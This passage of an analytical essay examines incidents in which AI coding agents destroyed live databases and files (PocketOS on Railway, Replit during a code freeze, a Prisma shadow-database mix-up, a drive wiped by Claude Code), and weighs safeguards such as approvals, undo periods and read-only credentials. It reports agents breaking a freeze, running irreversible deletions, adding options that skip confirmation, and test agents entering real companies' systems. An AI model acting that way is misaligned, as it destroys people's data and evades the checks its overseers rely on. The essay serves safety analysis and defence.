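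Requiring approval might have prevented the deletion, depending on what the approver saw. If Crane had received a request to approve deleting "volume 3d2c42fb" during a staging job, he could easily have taken it for part of the job. He would have been much less likely to approve the deletion if the request had included the name of the live database and the number of bookings it held. Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, for example by text message or email.

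Delayed deletion would have let Crane reverse the command, though it wouldn't have stopped it. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours when customers deleted them through its website, but commands sent by a program skipped that delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the company had extended the delay to those commands after the PocketOS incident. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

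For stored data, a two-day undo period is probably the best of the four safeguards. It works even if the agent ignores its instructions, the token grants too much access and everyone is asleep, and it requires only two days of extra storage. However, someone has to notice the loss in time. PocketOS's customers noticed at once. If an agent deleted an archive on Friday afternoon and nobody opened it until Monday, the undo period would have ended on Sunday.

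The delay also protects only against deleting a whole volume. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, docrocket-mad describes losing a business's bookings and financial records to a command inside the database, and asks Railway for the rescue that PocketOS had received. A forum reply explained that the safeguard didn't apply because the volume was intact, and that Railway couldn't reverse individual database commands. Even a deleted volume can be hard to recover. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a user describes reconnecting a deleted volume during the undo period, but it was still due for deletion and its files were inaccessible. Organisations should therefore practise recovering data before they rely on being able to do it.

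### Instructions that failed and permissions that were missing

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the live system (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*). The agent evidently kept its write access during the freeze, because without it the database would have rejected the deletion.

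A year later, a developer lost the database of a personal website about ten minutes after putting Claude Opus 5 to work on it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that he had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The agent used Prisma, a program for managing databases. To plan a change, that version of Prisma empties a disposable copy of the database, called a *shadow database*, and rebuilds the database's structure there. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied that one.

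*Incident 1676* (2026) in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, dates the event to 28 July and says that Prisma removed all 22 tables. Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования* reports that the developer recovered 96 pages and recreated the 21 that had no backup. The site had almost no users. The developer also said that the model had suggested the request that led to the deletion, so the human instruction came partly from the AI.

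TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a loss that followed a much clearer instruction. A developer told a coding agent to repair copies of his files and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 jobs went smoothly. In the eleventh, the agent emptied a test folder containing 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but pointed to the originals. It followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes.

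| Case | Written instruction | Enforced permission |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A rule against destructive git commands, which didn't clearly cover the deletion | The token allowed every operation |
| Replit, July 2025 | A code freeze, which the agent broke | The agent could still delete the database |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Prisma's manual warned against using the live address | The developer had given the agent access to the live database |
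| 48,218 files | The developer told the agent to leave the originals alone | The agent could still delete the originals |

In all four cases, the permission control that should have stopped the agent was missing, not bypassed. Written instructions, where they existed, didn't make up for the missing control.

Clearer instructions might not have helped much, because in at least three of these cases the agent treated live data as test data. An agent that makes this mistake can destroy live data while trying to follow the rule "never touch live data." A read-only credential blocks the write even if the agent is wrong about which database it has reached.

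In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Will Madden (2026) goes further and blames the tools. Madden writes for Prisma, which was promoting a new version, but the argument is sound. The new version plans changes without a shadow database, so nobody can give it the wrong address for one. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds the database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. Prisma plans to have a separate service make the changes, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs those credentials.

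People make the same mistake without an agent. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi describes personally giving Prisma the address of a live business database and losing every table. Railway said it couldn't restore them. Restricting only AI would leave that hazard in place, whereas a safer tool would protect against mistakes by both people and agents.

### Approval when nobody is there to give it

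Crane told ABC News that "every tool we've built is for a human in the loop", but that person is often absent. Life.ru's *«Это же безумие»* reports that a developer, Zack Cook, had switched off permission checks so that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could work for hours without him. These long sessions had gone without a problem until the agent deleted the contents of his computer's main drive, perhaps because it wrote one command incorrectly. His daily backups saved about 98 per cent of the data.

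Like the writer who gave Claude Code blanket permission, Cook had a good reason, because an agent that stops every few minutes can't do much overnight. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, advised Cook to use a mode in which software checks commands and blocks dangerous ones. Cherny thought this would very probably have prevented the loss.

But such a check has to recognise dangerous commands, and some look harmless. The command that emptied the database in July 2026 was *migrate diff*, and "diff" normally means comparing two versions of something. A filter that looked for words like "delete" would have let it through, and so might a person in a hurry. Antipov passes on the advice to ask for confirmation before any Prisma migration command. That would have caught this one, but it would also interrupt the developer for every harmless comparison.

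Sometimes the agent can give the approval itself. Madden explains that when a database tool won't run a destructive command unattended, its error message may include the option that skips the confirmation step, and an agent trying to finish its task adds that option. Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person explicitly consents.

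Approval rates, like the flood engineer's 400 agreements, are poor evidence of whether people check the requests. If one request in 2,000 would destroy something important, a developer who blocks only the dangerous ones approves 99.95 per cent, and one who reads nothing approves 100 per cent. Knowing how often people turn approval off would help more, because the approval rate leaves those developers out.

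Companies can instead have a senior engineer approve code written with AI before it goes live. That gives the reviewer more time and a better view of the whole change. But it would not have protected PocketOS, where the agent sent its command straight to Railway without changing any code.

Enforced barriers can also fail. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems without authorisation. Life.ru reported that one agent entered the systems of three real companies when its task involved a fictional one. Relying on a single barrier is therefore risky. If a narrow token and an undo period each failed to prevent a loss one time in 20, both would fail only one time in 400, provided their failures were independent. PocketOS seemed to have several protections, including a staging environment, the undo period on Railway's website and backups. One command got past all of them because the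 token gave access to the live system, the command skipped the undo period and the backups disappeared from view along with the data.

### What incident reports can't measure

These cases come from people who lost data and wrote about it. People rarely write about an agent that left the database alone or a read-only token that blocked a bad command, so the pattern in the table is weaker evidence. The cases show that written instructions can fail, but they can't show how often permissions succeed.

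Recorded failures alone also can't give a failure rate, because the rate depends on how many sessions developers ran with write access. A hundred destroyed databases in a year would be one for every 10,000 sessions if developers had run a million, but one for every 10 million if they had run a billion. To judge whether agents are worse than people, researchers would need the same figures for developers working by hand, who also cause such failures, as antjanlaban and azarapersi show.

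Even the basic facts of a recorded failure can be uncertain. The AI Incident Database lists three reports of the July 2026 loss, but one is the developer's own Reddit post and another dates the event to early August. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) mentions "significant data loss" and a 30-hour outage, while the AI Incident Database reports that Railway helped recover the data. Someone who counted losses from the OECD entry alone would record a permanent loss that Crane later said had been reversed.

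Hosting companies are best placed to collect better data. For each destructive command, a company like Railway could record whether a person or an agent sent it, what the credential allowed, whether anyone approved it, and whether the customer later reversed it. It would also need to count sessions where nothing went wrong and commands that permissions blocked. Records of reversed deletions would be especially useful because they reveal mistakes that did no lasting harm and that nobody would otherwise report.

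The company could then run a trial that randomly assigns willing customers to let their agents either write directly to live data or only read it and submit drafts, for the same kinds of task. Suppose direct access causes a serious loss once in 10,000 sessions and drafts halve that rate. The trial would need roughly half a million sessions in each group to detect the difference reliably, and more if the same few developers ran many of them. If the company instead counted mistaken deletions of any size, and these happened once in 500 sessions with direct access, about 25,000 sessions in each group would be enough to detect the same halving.

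The trial would also have to measure the harm restrictions cause, such as copying mistakes and delayed repairs. These harms are smaller and less dramatic than an emptied database, so they rarely appear in incident reports, but there could be many more of them.
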